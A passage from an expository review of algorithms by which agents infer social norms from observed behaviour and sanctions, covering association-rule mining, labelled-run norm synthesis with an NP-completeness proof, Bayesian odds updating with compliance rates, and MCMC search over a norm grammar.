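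In a sample run where agents could check candidate norms only with the punishers, all agents had identified the norm after 91 steps. When any agent who had already accepted the norm could confirm it, this took 7 steps. The improvement shows how quickly an answer spreads through a population, not how well the mining works. A false answer from the punishers could have spread just as quickly.

### When the offence is something that did not happen

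Obligations are harder than prohibitions to learn from sanctions. When someone litters, the record includes the offence, but when a restaurant customer forgets to tip, the record may contain only "order, eat, pay, depart" before the waiter yells. The customer also didn't sing, dance or wash the dishes, and the record doesn't show which omission mattered. Association rule mining finds patterns among events that occurred, so it can't find the missing tip by itself.

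The same researchers' algorithm for obligations solves this by comparing sanctioned customers with unsanctioned ones:

1. It divides the records into those with a sanction and those without.
2. It finds sequences that are common among the sanctioned customers, such as "pay, depart".
3. It searches the unsanctioned records for longer sequences that contain the same events in the same order, such as "pay, tip, depart".
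4. If a longer sequence is common enough among the records found in step 3, the extra event becomes a candidate obligation. The learner then asks a neighbour whether customers must tip after paying.

By watching compliant customers, the learner can therefore find the act that the offender left out, but it will also pick up acts that no norm requires. If everyone who tips also thanks the waiter, their behaviour supports a norm of thanking as strongly as a norm of tipping, and only the neighbour's answer can distinguish them.

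The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and 4 waiters who punished some of those who didn't. With a window of one event before each sanction, tipping was the only candidate norm in 1 of 20 attempts, and the learner missed it in 6. With a window of five, tipping was the only candidate in 17 of 20. A window of ten did no better, because at most five events came before a sanction.

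Neither of Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithms would find this norm. The basic version drops the obligation to tip as soon as one customer leaves without tipping. The corrected counting version, with both thresholds at 0.5, requires a tip on at least two thirds of visits, but if all customers visit equally often, only 54% of visits include one.

### When punishments are missing or misleading

If everyone complies with a norm, there are no sanctions to learn from, and if only a few people violate it, sanctions can be very rare. Suppose drivers break a norm on 1% of journeys and others punish a quarter of these violations. A newcomer then sees one sanction in every 400 journeys on average, and has to watch about 1,200 journeys to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

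Compliance can also make the learner forget a norm, because the learner regularly rechecks its norms and deletes any for which it no longer finds evidence of sanctions. In one restaurant simulation, the waiters stopped punishing at step 300, and by step 500 every agent had dropped the tipping norm. The waiters started punishing again at step 600, and by step 850 every agent had relearned it.

Dropping the norm may be correct if the waiters no longer care about tips. But sanctions would also stop if every customer had started to tip, and the learner would drop a norm that everybody was following. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges this problem and notes that the learner can learn the norm again after being punished.

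The prohibition algorithm doesn't use unpunished littering, so lax enforcement only slows it down. The obligation algorithm, however, groups customers who go unpunished for not tipping with the other unsanctioned customers, so their record of "pay, depart" counts against the tipping norm. Suppose each of the 46 customers visits once and the threshold for step 4 is 80%, as in one of the experiments. The waiters then have to punish at least 15 of the 21 customers who don't tip, or the true obligation fails the test. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of language models by marking every violation publicly.

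Delayed punishment can also hide the violation from the learner. If a speeding ticket arrives two days after the offence, the offence may no longer be in the learner's memory. Even a short delay can mislead. If a carer is reprimanded for passing the television, but only after handing out three plates, a learner that considers only the last three actions will see only the plates being handed out. The learner cannot observe some sanctions at all, as when people quietly think less of an offender.

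People also punish things that break no shared norm. In the park, the four punishers acted on their own dislike of litter. A newcomer who sees them shouting can't tell whether they are enforcing a rule that most visitors accept or one that only they care about. Asking other agents doesn't settle this, because those who confirm the norm learned it from the punishers, directly or through others. Cranefield and colleagues allow for such punishments in a model that combines sanctions with knowledge of agents' plans.

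A learner that uses the wrong algorithm can infer a false norm even from a genuine sanction. Every customer punished for not tipping has just paid and left, so the prohibition algorithm would infer that paying and leaving are forbidden. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests learning the obligations first to avoid such errors, but leaves this to future work.

### Runs labelled as good or bad

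A learner can infer from a sanction that a violation probably occurred, but sanctions follow only when somebody notices and reacts. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives a label with every run, positive if the run met the system's objective and negative if it didn't. The learner must find a norm that every negative run violates and no positive run violates.

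Their norms have three parts,

$$(\phi_C,\;Z(\phi_Z),\;\phi_D),$$

where Z is P for a prohibition or O for an obligation. The norm takes effect when the condition φ<sub>C</sub> becomes true and expires at the deadline φ<sub>D</sub>. In between, φ<sub>Z</sub> must not occur if the norm is a prohibition, and must occur if it is an obligation. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

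Under the no-violation assumption, the learner treats every run as positive, so a norm that forbids nothing always fits. A single negative run rules out this empty norm, because something in that run must count as a violation.

Labels don't guarantee that a suitable norm exists. Suppose the run (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>) is positive and (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>) is negative. The second run differs only by an extra step in s<sub>1</sub>, and no norm of this form can distinguish the two.

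### Why an exact fit is hard to find

Even when a suitable norm exists, finding it may take too long. Each of the norm's three parts can pick out any subset of the states that occur in the runs. With only ten states, there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or more than a billion, ways to choose the three subsets.

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable norm exists is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed norm against the runs, but a fast method for always deciding whether a suitable one exists would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

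The proof translates one of these problems, 3SAT, into a set of labelled runs. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The translation uses two special states, s and t. For each variable it adds a state u, meaning that the variable is true, and a state v, meaning that it is false. For prohibitions, the runs impose these constraints:

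- The run (s, t) is negative, but s alone and t alone are positive. The norm must therefore take effect at s and prohibit t.
- The run (s, v, u, t) is positive, so the norm has to expire before t. At least one of u and v must be a deadline.
- The run (s, v, t, s, u, t) is negative. If u and v were both deadlines, the norm would expire before each t and the run would comply, so at most one of them is a deadline.
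- Each clause gives a positive run from s to t through the three states that would make it true. At least one of these states must be a deadline.

A few more positive runs stop u and v from serving as the condition or the prohibited state. The deadline then gives each variable one truth value, and a suitable norm exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A similar proof works for obligations. Finding the smallest change that makes an existing prohibition fit the labels is also NP-complete, because if any amount of change is allowed, the problem is the same as finding a norm from scratch.

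### A bad outcome is not a violation

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, respond by no longer requiring an exact fit. Their method takes an existing prohibition, broadens or narrows its parts using states from the runs, and selects the version that agrees with the most labels. It runs in polynomial time but may miss the best norm.

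They tested it in 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre motorway, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed limit. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the limit, and the rest ignored it. A run was positive if the vehicle finished within 450 seconds and its carbon dioxide emissions stayed below a set level. The average shares in the table are from before any revision and add up to 101% because of rounding.

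| | Obeyed the speed limit | Broke the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Met the objective | 50% | 3% |
| Missed the objective | 44% | 4% |

These labels are almost unrelated to compliance. About 8% of the runs that missed the objective broke the limit, compared with about 6% of those that met it. A newcomer who treated every negative run as a violation and every positive run as compliant would be right about 54% of the time.

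Revising the limits raised their average agreement with the labels from 54% to 78%, measured on the same runs used to choose the revisions. Such revisions are useful to a road authority that wants a better speed limit. A newcomer who learned the revised limit would know how drivers should behave to meet the objective, but might still get fined under the limit in force.

To identify existing norms, a learner needs labels for compliance. It can use sanctions as labels, but they contain errors. If the learner treats every unsanctioned run as compliant and requires an exact fit, one unpunished litterer rules out the true norm. Choosing the norm that agrees with the most labels tolerates some errors. Compared with having no norm, a prohibition on littering classifies one more run correctly for each litterer who is punished and one fewer for each who isn't, so the learner will prefer it only if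 others punish more than half of the violations.

In one of the park simulations, punishers responded to only 25% of littering. A learner that maximised agreement would conclude that littering was allowed. Savarimuthu and colleagues' method can still find the norm because it ignores unpunished littering. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that a designer can replace simple agreement with a measure that weights the two kinds of error differently, but the right weights depend on how often violations go unpunished, which a newcomer doesn't know.

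## Estimating norms with a stated rate of compliance

A learner can compare how probable each observation would be with and without a norm, and adjust its belief in the norm accordingly. It then need not delete a norm after one violation, or ignore every violation that goes unpunished. Cranefield and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2016. It combines plan recognition and sanction mining, using both the routes agents take and the sanctions they receive. The learner needs a *compliance rate*, the probability that an agent decides to respect the norms when it chooses a plan.

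### Six kinds of norm and one rival hypothesis

The agents move through a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, like junctions joined by roads. A plan is a sequence of nodes from a start to a destination, and the observer knows all the plans. There are three kinds of obligation, each with a matching prohibition:

| Obligation | Prohibition | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n): visit n | never(n): do not visit n | On every journey |
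| next(k, n): go straight to n | not next(k, n): do not go straight to n | Each time the agent reaches k before its destination |
| eventually(k, n): visit n at some later point | never(k, n): do not visit n at any later point | Once the agent has passed k |

In the four-route network, the true norms are eventually(toll) and never(school).

For each candidate norm n, the learner keeps the odds of n against ∅, the hypothesis that there are no norms. Odds of 3 mean that the norm is three times as probable as there being no norms. After an observation D, the learner updates the odds with Bayes' rule:

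$$O(n:\varnothing\mid D)=O(n:\varnothing)\times\frac{p(D\mid n)}{p(D\mid\varnothing)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds before the observation. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the norm holds than if no norm holds.

Cranefield and colleagues use odds because several norms can be in force at once, so the probabilities of the candidate norms don't have to add up to one. They start every norm at the same odds, 0.5, so the exact value doesn't affect the ranking.

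An observation consists of a path and a record of the steps at which somebody reacted with a sanction. The learner calculates one likelihood ratio from the path and another from the reactions, and multiplies the odds by both.

### How an agent chooses a route

To calculate the first ratio, the learner needs a model of how norms affect behaviour. In this model, an agent lists all the plans that reach its goal and then decides whether to comply. If it complies, it discards the plans that violate the norm and picks one of the others at random, or gives up if none is left. If it doesn't comply, it picks at random from the full list. Cranefield and colleagues offer this as a simple basis for the calculation and do not claim that real agents work this way.

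The probability of an observed path is then

$$p_{\text{plans}}(o\mid n,g,P)=c\;\frac{\sum_{\pi\in P_g^{\,n}\cap P_o}w(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi\in P_g^{\,n}}w(\pi)}\;+\;(1-c)\;\frac{\sum_{\pi\in P_g\cap P_o}w(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi\in P_g}w(\pi)},$$

where

- o is the observed path, n the candidate norm and g the goal, meaning the start and the destination;
- P is the set of all plans, and π is a single plan;
- P<sub>g</sub> contains the plans that reach g, P<sub>g</sub><sup>n</sup> those among them that comply with n, and P<sub>o</sub> the plans that contain the observed path;
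- w(π) is the weight of a plan, which is larger for plans that agents prefer;
- c is the compliance rate.

The first fraction is the chance that a compliant agent takes the observed path, and the second is the chance that an agent who ignores the norm takes it. If no plan complies, the first term is zero, because a compliant agent would have stayed at home.

The compliance rate is usually lower than the share of runs without a violation, because an agent who ignores the norms can still choose a legal route by chance. Two of the four routes from A to D are legal, so if 10% of drivers ignore the norms, only 5% of journeys contain a violation. The 100 journeys used to test the counting version included five violations, which fits a compliance rate of 0.9.

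### The school prohibition at different compliance rates

Suppose all four routes have equal weight. Without norms, a driver takes each with probability 1/4. If the only norm is to avoid the school, drivers can comply by taking R1, R2 or R4. Each of these routes then has probability c/3 + (1 − c)/4, and dividing by 1/4 gives a likelihood ratio of 1 + c/3. Only a driver who ignores the norm takes R3, so its probability is (1 − c)/4 and its likelihood ratio is 1 − c.

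| Compliance rate | A compliant run multiplies the odds by | A violation multiplies them by | Compliant runs that offset one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing ever changes |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.3 | About 6 |
| 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.01 | About 16 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row represents the no-violation assumption. Once the odds are zero, no later run can raise them, so a norm that Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm has deleted never comes back. That algorithm and this method therefore eliminate the same norms when c is 1, as long as they consider the same candidates. At any lower rate, a violation reduces a norm's support by a finite amount, which later runs can restore.

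Even with c at 1, the Bayesian learner learns more from compliant runs than the basic algorithm does. The basic algorithm keeps every norm that fits the runs and treats them all alike, while the Bayesian learner also gives more support to norms that rule out more of the routes drivers could have taken. An obligation to visit D rules out no routes, so its likelihood ratio is always 1 and its odds stay at their starting value of 0.5. Oren and Meneguzzi had wanted a separate filter for such obligations.

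If c is 1 and each plan's weight is e<sup>R</sup>, where R is its reward, the plan formula becomes the one that Scobee and Sastry use for demonstrations in robotics. The compliance rate extends their model to demonstrators who sometimes ignore the constraint.

Unlike the counting version, the Bayesian method accounts for how often drivers would use a road if there were no norms. In the town with 25 equally popular routes, the counting version classified every route as forbidden because each carried only 4% of the traffic. With c at 0.99, each journey on a given route multiplies the odds that the route is banned by 0.01, and each journey on any other route multiplies them by only 1.04. After 100 journeys, 4 of them on the given route, the odds have fallen by a factor of about two million.

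On the 100 journeys from A to D, however, the two methods agree. With c at 0.9, the odds of the school prohibition rise by a factor of about 110 million, and the odds of any norm for or against the bridge or the market fall almost to zero. The odds of the toll obligation and of the false prohibition on the lane both rise by a factor of 1.5 billion.

### The separate evidence from sanctions

The second likelihood concerns the reactions. Let o be a path of ℓ steps, s the set of steps at which the observer saw a reaction, and v<sub>n</sub>(o) the set of steps at which the path violates norm n. Then

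$$p_{\text{sig}}(o,s\mid n)=\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}p_i,$$

where p<sub>i</sub> comes from this table:

| | Reaction at step i | No reaction at step i |
|---|---|---|
| Step i is in v<sub>n</sub>(o), a violation | u + (1 − u)qr | (1 − u)(1 − qr) |
| Step i is not in v<sub>n</sub>(o) | u | 1 − u |

Here q is the probability that somebody notices a violation, r is the probability that they then sanction it, and u is the probability that somebody punishes the agent at that step for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice. The observer can't tell such punishment from a sanction.

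Cranefield and colleagues set u to 0.01 and both q and r to 0.99. If there are no norms, every reaction is an unrelated punishment. A reaction to a violation of norm n therefore multiplies the odds of n by about 98, and a violation without a reaction multiplies them by 0.02. Steps that do not violate n leave its odds unchanged, whether or not anybody reacts.

Suppose a driver takes R3 and somebody shouts as the car passes the school. With a compliance rate of 0.7, the route multiplies the learner's odds of the school prohibition by 0.3 and the shout multiplies them by 98, so together they raise the odds by a factor of 29. With a compliance rate of 0.99, the combined factor is 0.98, so the odds barely change. At that rate, the observation requires either a rare driver who ignores an existing norm or a rare unprovoked shout where no norm exists, and the two are about equally unlikely.

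If nobody shouts, the combined factor is 0.006 at the lower rate and 0.0002 at the higher one. These small factors help the learner recover from unfair punishments. With c at 0.7, one unprovoked shout at a driver on the bridge multiplies the odds of a ban on the bridge by 29, but the next driver who crosses without being shouted at reduces them to about a sixth of what they were before the shout.

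Weak enforcement is also less of a problem for this learner than for one that picks the norm agreeing with the most labels. Suppose people punish only a quarter of violations, so qr is 0.25. A punished violation then multiplies the odds by about 26 and an unpunished one by 0.75. One punished violation and three unpunished ones together raise the odds by a factor of 11, not counting the evidence from the routes. The learner's values for q and r have to reflect the weak enforcement, though. If both were still 0.99, the same four violations would lower the odds by a factor of more than a thousand.

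People seem to combine the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people in the United States to judge whether a norm existed in two illustrated stories. In one story a diner left a tray on the table, and in the other a pedestrian dropped some paper. The violation lowered people's belief in the norm, but belief rose again if a bystander then asked the offender to put things right.

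People also take the punisher's motives into account, whereas the model has a single value of u for the whole society. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) reports an experiment in which 358 participants were told about invented societies where an authority punished an unfamiliar act. The punishment made participants much more convinced that the act was wrong if they had heard that the authority cared about justice. The effect was weaker if they had heard that it cared little. Raising u in the Bayesian model also weakens the evidence that a punishment provides. If u were 0.5 for a habitual complainer, a complaint about a violation would only double the odds of the norm. Cranefield and colleagues suggest adding a measure of trust, so that the learner could discount complaints from agents who often accuse trustworthy ones.

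### Norms scored one at a time

The lane prohibition gains as much support as the toll obligation because they permit the same routes. The learner compares each norm with the absence of all norms and doesn't check whether one norm makes another unnecessary. The toll obligation and the school prohibition together leave only R1 and R2. Adding the lane prohibition wouldn't change that, so a learner that scored sets of norms, with a mild preference for smaller sets, would leave it out. But the lane and school prohibitions also leave only R1 and R2, so that pair would gain as much support as the true pair.

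Scoring norms separately can also create false norms that some of the journeys violate. Suppose all drivers comply and take R1 and R2 equally often. Half of them then cross the bridge, whereas the learner would expect a quarter to cross if there were no norms. One possible explanation is an obligation to cross the bridge. A journey on R1 multiplies the odds of this obligation by 1 + 3c, and a journey on R2 multiplies them by 1 − c. For a compliance rate of 0.5, the two factors are 2.5 and 0.5, so each pair of journeys raises the odds by 25%. The odds rise at any compliance rate below two thirds.

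The market obligation gains the same support, although no route passes both places. A learner that obeyed both obligations could never travel from A to D. The extra traffic occurs because two other norms have closed R3 and R4. With c at 0.5, that pair of norms gains a factor of 2.25 from every two journeys, so a learner that scored sets of norms would rank it above either false obligation.

Cranefield and colleagues leave sets of norms for future work because the number of possible sets is very large. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) reports that the 2016 experiments had 1,932 candidate norms, of which seven were in force. These candidates form about 1.9 million pairs and about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> sets of seven. The original paper suggests ranking the norms individually first and then considering sets of the best ones.

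Weighting the plans removes some of the support for false norms but can also remove support for true ones. Cranefield and colleagues gave all plans equal weight in their examples, although they expect weights based on cost to speed up learning. With the weights from the robotics example (1 each for R1 and R2, 2 for R3 and 0.1 for R4) and c at 0.99, ten legal journeys multiply the odds of the school prohibition by about 770 and those of the lane prohibition by only 1.3. The odds of the toll obligation are also multiplied by only 1.3, since the lane is the only way to avoid the toll. The learner gets little evidence for either norm because hardly anybody would want to break it.

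### A compliance rate that is too high or too low

The designer supplies the compliance rate, and the method does not correct it. A wrong value has different effects in each direction. In the four-route network, a ban on passing the school gains support in the long run only if the share of journeys that pass it stays below a limit, which depends on the assumed rate:

| Assumed compliance rate | Limit on journeys past the school | Compliant runs that multiply the odds by 100 |
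|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.7% | 140 |
| 0.7 | 14.8% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 5.8% | 16 |
| 1 | No journey may pass it | 16 |

If the assumed rate of compliance is too high, the learner can come to reject a true norm. Suppose it assumes a rate of 0.99, but 30% of drivers ignore the norms. A quarter of these drivers take R3, so 7.5% of journeys pass the school. This is above the limit of 5.8%, so the odds of the true prohibition fall as the learner observes more journeys. With an assumed rate of 0.7, the odds rise.

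An assumed compliance rate of 0.99 leaves a fair amount of room for error, because the limit of 5.8% corresponds to 23% of drivers ignoring the norms. Most of the harm comes from raising the assumed rate from 0.99 to 1, which hardly changes the benefit from a compliant run but means that a single violation rules out a norm.

If the assumed compliance rate is too low, the learner is slower to accept true norms and can mistake preferences for norms. Suppose the town has no norms, but many drivers dislike the traffic by the school, so only 10 of 100 journeys go that way. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.7 multiplies the odds of a ban by about 930. A learner that assumes 0.99 divides the odds by about 700 million, because at that rate a real ban would have kept more drivers away.

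No single compliance rate is right for every town. Drivers might make only 10 journeys in 100 past the school because they dislike traffic, or because the route is prohibited and 40% of drivers ignore the prohibition. The learner needs either the correct plan weights or some sanctions to distinguish these explanations.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied a similar parameter. Their learner infers what people want from their choices, and a number β expresses how reliably people choose the best option. They found that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side. Two of their proofs have counterparts here:

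- If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever value of β the learner assumes. Likewise, a compliant run never lowers the odds of a true norm, whatever the assumed compliance rate.
- If a person chooses badly, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Likewise, a violation multiplies the odds of a true norm by 1 − c, which falls to zero as c approaches 1.

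Their advice applies only partly to norms, because these proofs concern the true reward and do not show how many false rewards the learner would accept. Assuming a low compliance rate keeps the learner from rejecting true norms, but it also leads the learner to accept more false norms based on preferences.

Ghosal and colleagues also show how a learner might estimate the parameter β. They first had people make choices for a known reward, then estimated β from those choices. In simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β. A newcomer could similarly measure how often drivers obey a posted speed limit and assume the same rate for unwritten norms. This would help only if drivers take both kinds of norm equally seriously.

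Another option is to estimate a separate compliance rate for each candidate norm from the same observations. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) did this for relations between countries, and its highest-ranked norm was an obligation that countries had fulfilled only 22.5% of the time. If the estimated rate can be that low, behaviour that is merely more common than expected can be mistaken for a norm.

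Human observers appear to allow for a moderate amount of deviance. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants watched small groups of cartoon characters, some of whom moved in the way a possible norm required. When three quarters of a group conformed, participants thought the norm probably existed, even though one character deviated. They were undecided when half conformed, and when only a quarter did, they thought the norm probably did not exist.

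### The comparison of three methods

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method against sanction mining and the counting version on a random graph of 35 nodes. The travellers chose routes by the model described above, and the observer could see sanctions. In each repetition a learner watched 20 journeys, and the experimenters varied the probability that a traveller ignored the norms. The Bayesian learner then obeyed the 18 norms with the highest odds. Precision and recall again refer to plans, not norms.

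These are the averages after 20 journeys, with precision and recall in percent:

| Probability of ignoring the norms | Method | Norms inferred | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Bayesian | 18.0 | 64.8 | 95.5 |
| | Sanction mining | 8.0 | 45.0 | 5.2 |
| | Counting | 27.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Bayesian | 18.0 | 67.4 | 85.1 |
| | Sanction mining | 16.5 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| | Counting | 25.2 | 0 | 0 |
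| 0.6 | Bayesian | 18.0 | 62.3 | 81.0 |
| | Sanction mining | 17.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Counting | 25.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Bayesian | 18.0 | 56.8 | 74.2 |
| | Sanction mining | 16.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | Counting | 26.2 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian method does best in every row, but violations can't explain why the counting version does so badly. Its precision and recall are already zero after five journeys in the 0.01 condition, where there is a 95% chance that all five travellers had decided to comply. Even for 20 travellers, the chance is 82%.

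It fails because it infers too many norms. After five journeys it had inferred about 28, when only seven were in force, and together they ruled out every legal plan. An agent that rejects every plan breaks no prohibitions, but it also gets nothing done. Cranefield and colleagues attribute the precision scores of zero to agents wrongly rejecting compliant plans, although a zero might suggest that an agent constantly breaks norms.

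The Bayesian learner was less constrained partly because the experimenters limited it to 18 norms. They set no such limit on the counting version, though they could have, for example, kept only the 18 norms with the best ratios. A comparison with equal limits would show more clearly how much the odds themselves contribute.

Sanction mining probably does badly when violations are rare because most of the punishments it learns from have nothing to do with norms. On a path of five nodes, there is about a 5% chance of at least one unrelated punishment, while the chance of a genuine sanction is at most about 1% if 1% of travellers ignore the norms. The paper attributes the failures of both rival methods to inferring many more norms than the Bayesian one, but this doesn't fit sanction mining, which inferred fewer than 18 on average in every condition.

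The norms in the test were expressed in the Bayesian method's language, with its "next" and "eventually" conditions. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged the other methods, but consider the comparison valid because they measured behaviour instead of counting matching norms. Measuring behaviour helps when a method learns a different norm that has the same effect as the true one. It doesn't help a method that cannot express "do not visit n after k", because such a method must either forbid n everywhere or allow it everywhere, and both choices can reduce its score. The travellers in the test also behaved exactly as the Bayesian model assumes, and real travellers would not.

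The first column gives the probability that a traveller ignores the norms, not the probability that the traveller breaks them. In the four-route network, a traveller who always ignores the norms would still take a legal route half the time. Cranefield and Dhiman later replaced the term "non-compliance" with "non-normative behaviour" for this reason. In the last condition the true compliance rate is zero, so if the learner has the correct rate, the routes give no evidence and it learns only from sanctions. The paper reports no test in which the learner is deliberately given a wrong rate.

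The Bayesian method's scores also need a baseline. With 1% of travellers ignoring the norms, its recall rose from 43% after one journey to 96% after twenty, but its precision rose only from 63% to 65%. The learner accepted more of the legal plans without getting noticeably better at avoiding illegal ones. A driver in the four-route network who knows no norms has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Cranefield and colleagues don't report these figures for their graph, so it is unclear how much of the 65% comes from learning.

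The shape of the graph may have contributed to this. Cranefield and Dhiman note that it was a tree, in which only one direct route joins any two nodes, so each goal had a single plan unless travellers could double back. When there is only one plan, a journey that complies with a candidate norm has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the traveller had no alternative to avoid. Routes could only count against norms, as in the basic algorithm, and the 18 norms with the highest odds would often come from a large group of tied norms that nobody had broken.

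The paper states that the experimenters repeated each test 50 times, but the averages in the comparison don't fit this. For example, sanction mining inferred an average of 7.35 norms in one condition, which is possible with 20 whole-number counts but not with 50. With only 20 repetitions, the gaps between the methods would still be large, but small differences between conditions, such as the Bayesian method's higher precision at 0.3 than at 0.01, would be weak evidence of a real difference.

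Other experiments compared the Bayesian learner with and without sanctions over 100 journeys. Precision started at about 60% with sanctions and 55% without, and most of the improvement came in the first ten journeys. When 30% of travellers ignored the norms, seeing sanctions raised precision but lowered recall, possibly because unrelated punishments made the learner refuse some legal plans. The paper's conclusion is nevertheless that sanctions substantially improve recall.

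In the 2016 tests, the number of norms in force made no clear difference. Precision and recall rose slightly as the number increased from one to seven, but the results varied too much between repetitions to establish a trend. In a short 2015 account, Cranefield and colleagues had reported compliant behaviour at least 70% of the time with many norms and up to 99% with few, at low levels of violation.

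## Searching a large language of norms, in a robot task and in news records

Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian learner updates the odds of every candidate norm after each observation, so it needs a list of candidates in advance. Listing them is practical for six kinds of norm on a small graph, but not when a norm can depend on a series of earlier events, because the series can have any length. Cranefield and Dhiman replace the list with a grammar that can generate every norm in the language, and use a random search to find the norms that best explain the runs.

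### Building norms from a grammar

In the robot task, an arm moves coloured blocks between three zones. The possible norms are expressions built from a *probabilistic grammar*, a set of rules that each have a probability. A program builds an expression through a series of random choices. With probability 0.5 it stops at "no norm". Otherwise it chooses an obligation or a prohibition, possibly with a permission attached, and then fills in colours, shapes and zones. The product of the probabilities of all these choices is the expression's *prior*, its probability before the learner has seen any runs.

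Under one norm from this grammar, a robot that has put a circular block and then a green square in zone 2 must put the next block in zone 3 if it is a blue triangle. Each earlier move in such a norm can have any of four colours (counting "any colour"), four shapes and three zones, which makes 48 combinations. The grammar allows 110,592 obligations that depend on two earlier moves and more than five million that depend on three.

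The prior favours short expressions, because each additional part multiplies the probability by another number below one. It also favours general ones, since "any" is more probable than a particular colour or shape.

### One step of the search

The search uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, in a form that Cranefield and Dhiman adapted from *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019). It holds one expression θ at a time. In each step:

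1. The search picks one part of θ at random, with equal probability for every part.
2. The grammar generates a new part of the same kind, which turns θ into a proposal θ*.
3. The search moves to θ* with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{|\theta|}{|\theta^{*}|}\times\frac{p(\text{runs}\mid\theta^{*})}{p(\text{runs}\mid\theta)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at θ. Here |θ| is the number of parts in θ.

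The prior doesn't appear in this formula because the proposals come from the grammar. The search already proposes improbable parts less often, so including the prior would count it twice. The ratio of sizes remains because any given part of a longer expression is less likely to be picked.

Suppose the true norm forbids putting red blocks in zone 1, and 10% of runs ignore it. Each run moves one red block and one green block. In ten runs, the red block never goes to zone 1 and the green block goes there three times. The search's current candidate norm bans green blocks from zone 1. The search picks the colour as the part to change and draws red from the grammar.

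A ban on one zone leaves two zones for that block instead of three. Compared with having no norm, a run that complies with the ban is therefore 1.45 times as probable, and a run that breaks it is 0.1 times as probable. Over the ten runs, the combined factor is 1.45⁷ × 0.1³, or 0.013, for the green ban and 1.45¹⁰, or 41, for the red ban. Replacing the green ban with the red one makes the runs about 3,000 times as probable, so the search accepts the change. It would accept the reverse change only about once in 3,000 attempts.

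If the search continues for long enough, the share of steps it spends at each expression approaches that expression's *posterior* probability, which combines the prior with the evidence from the runs. Cranefield and Dhiman also multiply the prior by 0.1 for expressions that explain the runs no better than having no norm, so that the search doesn't spend much of its time on norms unrelated to the task.

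### Permissions as exceptions

In this grammar, a permission is an explicit exception that overrides an obligation or a prohibition, whereas in the earlier methods it was just the absence of a prohibition. The care home might forbid carers to pass in front of the television but permit it when they are carrying hot soup. Without exceptions, a learner that sees a carer pass with soup must either drop the prohibition or count the carer as disobedient. With exceptions, it can keep the prohibition and infer that the home permits passing with hot soup.

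The learner can weigh disobedience against an exception. Suppose robots must put the next block in zone 2, square blocks may have an exception for zone 3, and 10% of robots ignore the norms. These are the probabilities of each placement of a square block:

| | Obligation only | Obligation with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Square goes to zone 2 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Square goes to zone 3 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

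Each square in zone 3 multiplies the odds of the exception by 14.5, and each square in zone 2 roughly halves them. In the long run, the exception gains support only if more than about 20% of these squares go to zone 3. If disobedience were the only cause, about 3% would go there, so occasional violations don't make the learner infer a false exception. The exception also has a lower prior because it makes the expression longer.

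### False norms that the prior removes or keeps

The prior favours norms without additions that change nothing. Cranefield and Dhiman give the example of adding a permission to put green triangles in zone 1 to an obligation that concerns only blue triangles. Green triangles were already allowed there, so every run is equally probable with and without the permission. No observation can change the odds between the two versions, so the shorter one remains more probable.

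The same preference would remove the false prohibition on the lane in the four-route network. But this grammar allows only one obligation or prohibition per expression, so it can't express the true pair of norms.

The preference for general norms can lead the learner to infer false ones. Suppose the real norm forbids putting green squares in zone 1, and the only green block in the task is a square. A shorter, stricter norm that bans all green blocks there fits the runs equally well and has a higher prior, so the learner prefers it. The mistake makes no difference until the robot has to move a green triangle.

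As in the earlier methods, a robot's preferences can lead the model to infer false norms, because it assumes that a compliant robot is equally likely to choose any permitted zone.

### The block-moving experiment

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to clear five blocks from part of its workspace, in any order. Under the true norm, after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, but it was permitted to put square blocks in zone 3. The observer saw no sanctions, but it was told the share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm, a share that a real newcomer would have to estimate.

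Cranefield and Dhiman varied this share from 0 to 0.55 and ran three trials at each value. Each trial used ten separate searches of 4,800 steps. The table gives some of the results for an agent that adopts the expression the searches visited most often. Precision and recall again refer to behaviour.

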